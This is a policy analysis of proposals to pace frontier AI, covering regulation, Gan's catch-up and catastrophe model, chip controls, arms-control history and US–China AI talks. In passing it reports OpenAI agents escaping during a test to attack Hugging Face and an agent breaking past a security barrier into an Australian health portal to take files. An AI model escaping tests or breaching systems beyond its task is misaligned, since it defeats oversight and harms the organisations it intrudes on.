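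The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide sales for not complying, and order them to withdraw a model. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so one government can make foreign AI safer on its own. But a company can keep a model out of Europe and go on developing it elsewhere.

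China's regulators can block a chatbot's public release, but their rules exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. This exemption leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a check before release would have come too late.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let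 the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's model of racing companies.

### A voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its four layers are controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

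Outside audits could still be useful, because governments currently see little of what happens inside AI companies. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. For now, a company that breaks its promises risks only its reputation.

A voluntary promise to slow down would not achieve much more unless every company made it. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for the whole industry, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls less than it would if they all adopted that pace.

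### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing AI development. A few days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was needed. Nine hours passed between the first and fourth endorsements of a slowdown by leading laboratories, according to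 *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

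His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Companies can't simply agree to slow down, because some forms of coordination could be illegal without government support.

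In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and resident evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over AI research completely. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

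The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, wants to go much further. Its domestic proposals include a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's AI and the government caps that risk. In the group's worked example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. But Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

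The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence. A country with a long lead might manage alone if a year or two is enough, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it takes ten. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI turn out well. Nobody has good evidence for the longer estimate either, but being wrong about the shorter one would be much more dangerous.

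### Do such rules protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect the leading companies of asking for rules that would keep competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits that would ruin a small one.

How much a rule protects the leading companies depends on its design. California's main requirements apply only to large developers, so they put little burden on newcomers. A cap on how capable AI may become would hurt the leaders most, because everyone else could catch up. A rule that slowed every company equally would keep the leaders ahead.

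Countries can make the same complaint. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". A law that bound only American companies would not slow China down, but Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips. The Chinese government could easily see that combination as an American plan to slow down only after making sure that China stayed behind.

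### How long can a leader stop?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his model of the takeoff period to two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's discoveries. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead on some scale of capability. The follower gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion, so it is advancing at 5 points a month and is six months behind. Now the leader stops. If the follower kept up its speed, it would catch up in six months. But once the gap has shrunk to 15 points, diffusion brings only 2 points a month, and near the end the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own research. In a simple version of the model, the time it needs is

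catch-up time = ln(1 + diffusion ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap closed each month

Here that is ln(5) ÷ 0.133, or 12 months. These numbers are close to Gan's, where diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan took the 12-month figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project as inputs and calculated how much diffusion they imply. By this calculation, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. China has roughly a sixth as much computing power as the United States, which would give it about 40% of the American speed, since research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power.

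When Gan raises the speed of the follower's own research to 42% of the leader's and keeps the six-month lag, the follower catches up in 7.6 months. That may be a better estimate for the United States and China than 12 months.

The leading country can slow its AI development for longer than it can stop it. In the main version of the model, it stays ahead indefinitely if it uses at least 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. Its lead still shrinks, though, which leaves less time to react if something goes wrong. The common rule that works best without a foreign rival sets the share at 0.06%, which would let the follower overtake it after about 14 months.

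### How a rule at home can raise the world's risk

In this model, either country's AI can cause a catastrophe for both. The follower does safety research at half the leader's rate, so its AI is more dangerous at any level of capability. The next table shows what happens when the leader adopts a rule and the follower continues at full speed. The middle columns assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by disabling it. The last column drops that assumption.

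| Rule in the leading country | Chance of catastrophe | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI | Chance if the follower's AI stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Stop for 12 months and move research capacity to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, no limit on speed | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
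| Researchers may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The ceiling on risk looks sensible. It slows development just enough to keep the risk in any month below a set level, and moves the freed computing power to safety work. If the leader has no follower, the ceiling cuts its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. The rule that researchers use only models that are some months old cuts it to 68%, because older models speed up AI research less.

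Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous. In an open race, the leader finishes and ends the danger while the follower's AI is still fairly weak. If the leader slows at the last stage, the follower has time to reach that stage too, with less safety knowledge. The follower's share of the total risk then rises from 13% to 47% under the ceiling.

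The best rules in the table slow the leader earlier or spread the delay over the whole period, and they use the time for safety research. If the leader stops for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 29% when safety researchers get all the spare computing power and 71% when customers get it. A 12-month pause is also less effective when the takeoff is slower. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best 12-month pause leaves the risk at 49%.

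All of these gains depend heavily on what the winner can do about its rival's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous, the 12-month pause only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 94%, and the ceiling on risk, which otherwise makes things worse, makes no difference. Disabling China's most advanced AI could also start a war, which the model does not include.

These results suggest that a leader could help itself with less sacrifice by giving away its safety research. Under the 12-month pause, the chance of catastrophe in the last column falls from 94% to 62% if the follower does as much safety research as the leader normally does. It falls to 47% if the follower keeps its own slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A country can publish safety findings without a treaty, but it can't make its rival use them, and some may also help make AI more capable.

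Many ordinary safety rules barely reduce a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can adopt them and stay ahead because it has ten times as much computing power as China. A 30-day test before release would shorten a seven-month lead by about a month. The loss need not grow with each new model, because developers could work on the next one during the test. A country faces a difficult trade-off between safety and its lead only when rules are strict enough to slow research itself.

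### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, when the company expects AI to be capable enough to transform economies and armies. Anthropic sees two main benefits in such a lead.

One benefit of a lead is time. If Chinese models are only a few months behind, companies will feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments will hesitate to regulate. A longer lead would ease both problems. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Amodei said that a country two years ahead of China could use six months of its lead to make its AI safe and still be in front. If it were level with China, he said, it would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would dominate it.

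The other benefit is political. Anthropic argues that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and that it should be democracies. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and some of those people refuse, but AI could do the work without them. In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, keep them from its adversaries and admit other countries that accepted its standards.

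Anthropic also doubts that Chinese companies take enough care. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This gap is large, but it shows how easily people can misuse a model, not how likely its developers are to lose control of a more powerful one. American developers have also had serious incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

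The political argument is weaker if AI also threatens democracy at home. Amodei, who takes this danger seriously, wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and doubts that it is safe to give either governments or companies complete control of such powerful systems. If he is right, an American lead won't protect democracy unless the country passes laws like this ban before the technology arrives.

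Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since it competes with Chinese developers and says they copy its models. That is a reason to look closely at the evidence that the policy works, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Do chip controls keep China behind?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding the other side back. Holding the other side back is better for safety because it adds to the lead without making the leader rush. The United States mostly does this by controlling chip exports.

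In October 2022 the American government banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. It tightened the ban a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. The Trump administration then loosened parts of the ban and licensed some sales, but tightened controls again with its November 2026 rule on chip clusters abroad.

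Amodei has also backed two bills. MATCH would press allied countries to adopt the American limits on chipmaking machines, and OVERWATCH would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as undecided between making chip deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and calls something in between the most likely outcome.

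The controls have clearly limited China's supply of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a lack of computing power is a main obstacle. They have little reason to exaggerate the shortage, because it makes their companies look weak, although doing so might help persuade Washington to sell them more chips.

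It is less clear that the controls have held back Chinese models. Their average lag of seven months is small for such a large difference in computing power. Anthropic attributes the small lag to Chinese companies getting around the controls. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation.

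This explanation is plausible, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame the loopholes if they keep up. The next year will provide better evidence, as the government closes one of the largest loopholes and American companies crack down on distillation. If Chinese models still trail by only seven months at the end of 2027, the case for controls will look much weaker. DeepSeek's researchers think the lag could be nine months without distillation, but that is still well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for, so most of the remaining lag would have to come from restricting chips.

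Gan's model gives a rough idea of what each measure might add:

| Change for the follower | Longest pause for the leader | Chance of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

Limits on chips would slow the follower's own research, while protection against spying and distillation would slow diffusion. Nobody knows whether halving diffusion is harder than cutting China's research speed by a quarter, so the table doesn't show which policy would reduce the risk more for the same effort. All of these changes add a few months at most. Most of the benefit of slower diffusion also depends on the leader using the extra time to pause for longer. If the leader still pauses for only 12 months, the risk falls to 25% instead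 of 18%.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

A longer lead lets the leader be more cautious without falling behind, but the leader may still go as fast as it can. American companies have led since at least 2023, and none has used its lead to wait for safety research to catch up. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, although it was months ahead of every Chinese developer.

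This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because an American company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese one caught up. The companies could use the national lead only if they all slowed down together, which would require a law or the government's help with coordination. People who want to stay ahead for the sake of safety therefore also need a limit on speed at home. Amodei proposes both, but Trump has so far accepted only staying ahead.

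Even a government willing to slow down might never feel far enough ahead to do so. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes AI as the main source of military power and treats every extra month of lead as worth having. An official who believed that would find it hard to give up six months of lead for a danger that might not exist. A rule set in advance would help, such as a law requiring slower development whenever independent tests show that China is more than a year behind.

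### Would controls make the rivalry worse?

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and once it can, the controls lose their effect. Some American officials, including David Sacks, have used the same reasoning to defend selling chips to China.

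Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls began, and that it still can't buy or build the machines needed to make the best chips. Chip sales to China don't seem to have slowed that effort. In EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that after Chinese companies obtained and copied leading technology, some policymakers feel misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry.

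How much China's self-sufficiency in chips matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it comes by 2028, a delay of three or four years would last until then, and it would hardly matter that China could make its own chips in 2032. If it comes in 2040, the controls will have led China to build a chip industry that nobody can restrict, and the United States will have lost a bargaining tool it might have used to get an agreement. Supporters of controls tend to expect powerful AI soon, so their position is consistent, but the policy would do harm if their forecast is wrong.

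China could also respond by racing harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. But Anthropic thinks China will be most willing to talk about safety when the American lead is large.

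Both could be partly right. A country that is far behind has more to gain from limits on AI, but also more reason to suspect that the limits exist to keep it behind. The controls would be more useful for safety if the United States said what China could do to have them lifted, because China would then have something to gain from restraint, which controls with no end date don't offer.

In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) recommends restricting sensitive technology without separating the American and Chinese economies. He warns that a complete break would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. It would also remove one reason both governments hesitate before a confrontation.

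### Could China strike or steal first?

Stealing an AI model is much cheaper than building one, and a thief gets the capability without the safety work that went with it. Better security is therefore one of the few measures that both supporters and critics of a race should want. It protects the lead, keeps dangerous models away from careless users and doesn't directly threaten anyone. But companies don't yet know how to keep out the most capable state hackers, so anyone planning to pause AI development for a year should allow for the possibility that China already has a copy of the leader's best model.

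China has more reason to attack the technology if it can't steal it. Katzke and Futerman predict such attacks, and players in the Intelligence Rising games often carried them out. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression instead. That may be true once the advantage exists, but while the United States is still building a lead of 12 to 24 months, a rival that expects to be helpless within a year has a reason to act before then.

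Rendall and colleagues doubt that any government would risk nuclear war over work that looks harmless. That is reasonable for today's data centres, but AI is looking less harmless. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, a Chinese security analyst compared China to a fighter still sharpening swords while the other side sets up a machine gun. An American government that wanted a long lead without a war would have to convince people like this analyst that it would not use its advantage to disarm China, which it can't do alone.

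## How well have agreements between rivals worked so far?

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology and then kept their word, mostly when each could see what the other was doing and had little to gain by cheating. The United States and China have discussed AI since 2023, and their leaders met three times in 2026, but they have not publicly agreed to limit how fast or how far either develops it.

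### Nuclear limits that satellites could check

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for defences against long-range missiles. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each country checked on the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

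This worked well for anything large. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders denied the violation for years, but in 1989 they admitted it and agreed to take the radar down. The freeze was less successful because it covered launchers but not warheads. Both countries complied but put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing.

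The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, though the end of the Cold War probably contributed as much to this decline as the treaties did.

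The limits lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting long-range weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years. An AI agreement that lasted about 10 years would give safety researchers far more time than any lead the United States could realistically gain.

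### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but didn't learn how large the programme was until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged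 the programme in 1992.

The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors thought the same, the treaty failed partly because they could not tell real restraint from a secret programme, and in a trust dilemma that doubt is enough to restart the race.

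Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### A treaty that mostly restrained other countries

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks their reactors and nuclear material.

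President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is uncertain how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because many countries did not want a bomb or relied on American protection.

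The checks had a serious gap, because inspectors mainly visited places that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Stronger rules introduced in 1997 give inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to accept them. In North Korea, inspectors did notice that the government's figures were wrong more than a decade before its first test, but nobody was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the programme.

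The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during their own arms race. It is an encouraging precedent for a US–Chinese agreement to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else, but a poor one for an agreement in which the two countries slow their own AI development.

### A treaty that paid for itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments phased out the chemicals. Poorer countries got more time and, from 1990, money from a common fund. Members may not trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

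Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Governments report their own production, which would be weak evidence by itself, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell quickly.

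The cuts were also in the United States' own interest. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country joined. The United States therefore had no reason to cheat, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. A country that slows AI alone can't expect a similar gain, because most of the danger may come from the rival that carries on.

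### What made the difference

| Agreement | Could others see a violation? | What could a violator gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet nuclear limits | Usually, if it involved missiles or large buildings | A limited edge, since the other side could still retaliate | Deep cuts, until relations soured |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly ever | A secret weapon | A huge Soviet violation |
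| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Often, but sometimes late | A nuclear deterrent | Nine nuclear states instead of 15 to 25 |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, in the air | Cheaper chemicals | Almost complete success |

Four cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that being able to detect cheating matters most when cheating is tempting. With AI, cheating looks both tempting and hard to detect. A country that believed superintelligence would bring lasting dominance would have more to gain from cheating than any party to these treaties. It would also be hard to tell from above what a data centre's chips were computing, even though the building itself is easy to see.

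Even when inspection is possible, states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because the openness needed to prove a state is complying can also show a rival where the state is weak and how to attack it. Arms control is possible only if some level of openness can prove compliance without revealing enough to help the rival attack.

Suppose we could grade inspectors' access from 0 to 100, and the United States needs at least 60 to be confident that China is complying, but China thinks anything above 40 would help the United States attack. No agreement is possible, even if both would be safer with one. If China protected its facilities well enough to tolerate 70, the two could agree on any level from 60 to 70. A less intrusive method of checking that gave the United States the same confidence at 35 would also make an agreement possible.

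Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases: the Cold War, the arms races between the world wars, and Iraq after the Gulf War. Together, these account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up in the past two centuries. The United States used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, and it bombed the country in December 1998. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by then but kept obstructing the inspectors. This behavior makes more sense if Iraq feared that they might pass information to the United States.

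The theory also helps explain why the superpowers reached agreement in 1972 and not earlier. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev treated the offer as a plan for spying, with some reason, because American planners knew little about where Soviet forces were. By 1972 both countries had submarines that could survive a first strike, and each was already photographing the other by satellite. A treaty verified by satellite photographs therefore revealed very little new.

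With AI, countries would fear that inspections could lead to theft as well as attack. An inspector with enough access to a model to see what it can do may also be able to copy it. China might worry more that inspections would show the United States which buildings to bomb.

### The first talks on AI

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 alongside the United States and 26 other countries. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it required no specific action. Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI.

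US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and discussed AI's risks and how the world should govern it, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific statement the two countries have both made about AI. They gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine in charge of its arsenal, and neither can check that the other is complying.

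Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) quotes him saying they talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The two leaders also agreed to restart government talks.

### Washington: a dialogue and a warning channel

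Before meeting Xi in Washington on September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI where it was and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), doesn't support his claim about China's position. In it, Xi calls for continued talks and human control of the technology, and says the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

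The governments then published almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both announce a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

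The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. CCTV News reports that an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in June ran into a security barrier, broke into an Australian government health portal and took internal files. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning through the channel could stop China from retaliating.

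But a channel works only if people use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It isn't clear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News he understood it was already running, but in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of the countries setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington and Moscow first used their Cold War hotline in 1963, about two months after signing the agreement to create it.

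### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Their governments' accounts differ much more than they did in September:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Both leaders favour at least "minimum guardrails" | No mention |
| Military AI | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Loss of control | Both leaders have a strong interest in superintelligence | AI should always remain under human control |
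| Next step | A dialogue that shares testing methods | More communication on AI's risks, and an action plan for relations in general |

The guardrails come from a television interview with Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant, so the guardrails can't restrict anyone. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

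Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. A fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Trump listed superintelligence with farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation, which makes superintelligence sound more like a trade opportunity than a shared danger.

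The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who described it in an interview the next day. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower and could allow an AI system to choose a drone's target or launch a small cyberattack on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

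Bessent may have been right despite China's silence. Official summaries leave a lot out, and Xi had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons. But China can more easily abandon a promise that only the United States has described.

Having a human involved may not help much either. CCTV News recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear material. People were involved throughout, but the mistake went uncaught until an officer checked the chatbot's work, just in time to prevent the boarding.

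### Did the November dialogue meet?

There is no public sign that the talks planned for November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and some outlets reported his speech as the dialogue's launch. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. On November 24, after the summit, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin, again described the next round as set for November and did not say whether it had taken place.

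As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a session or published a result. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Either way, the dialogue is not known to have produced a shared test, a definition of an incident or a limit on development.

Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but points out that reporting an incident helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Those requirements would still come too late for an AI system that escapes during testing.

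### What scientists have agreed

American and Chinese scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, sets out priorities for AI safety research. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Its steering committee includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, the Chinese Turing Award winner.

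The document treats loss of control as a practical research problem. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that let a system undermine human control, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A companion report on AI agents adds ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent while it is working.

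Bengio and colleagues argue that countries can share much of this research while giving up little or no competitive advantage. In Gan's two-country model, the country that is behind could halve the chance of catastrophe by adopting half of the leader's safety progress during a 12-month pause.

But the Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and its contributors don't have to follow it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better science won't be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

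Scientists have influenced rivals before. From 1957, American and Soviet researchers met at the Pugwash conferences, where they discussed, among other things, why missile defences might speed up the arms race. When American officials proposed limits on such defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected them. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists' contacts helped change Soviet minds, although the cost of missile defences was also a good reason to limit them.

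### Do the talks build trust or provide cover?

So far, the only concrete steps the two governments have agreed to take on AI are holding talks and opening a warning channel. Neither government has to delay a model, accept testing or admit inspectors. Their statements on military AI would limit what they do, but include no way to check whether they comply.

Supporters of the talks can reply that arms control also started small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, banned most nuclear tests later that year, and agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side fears. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

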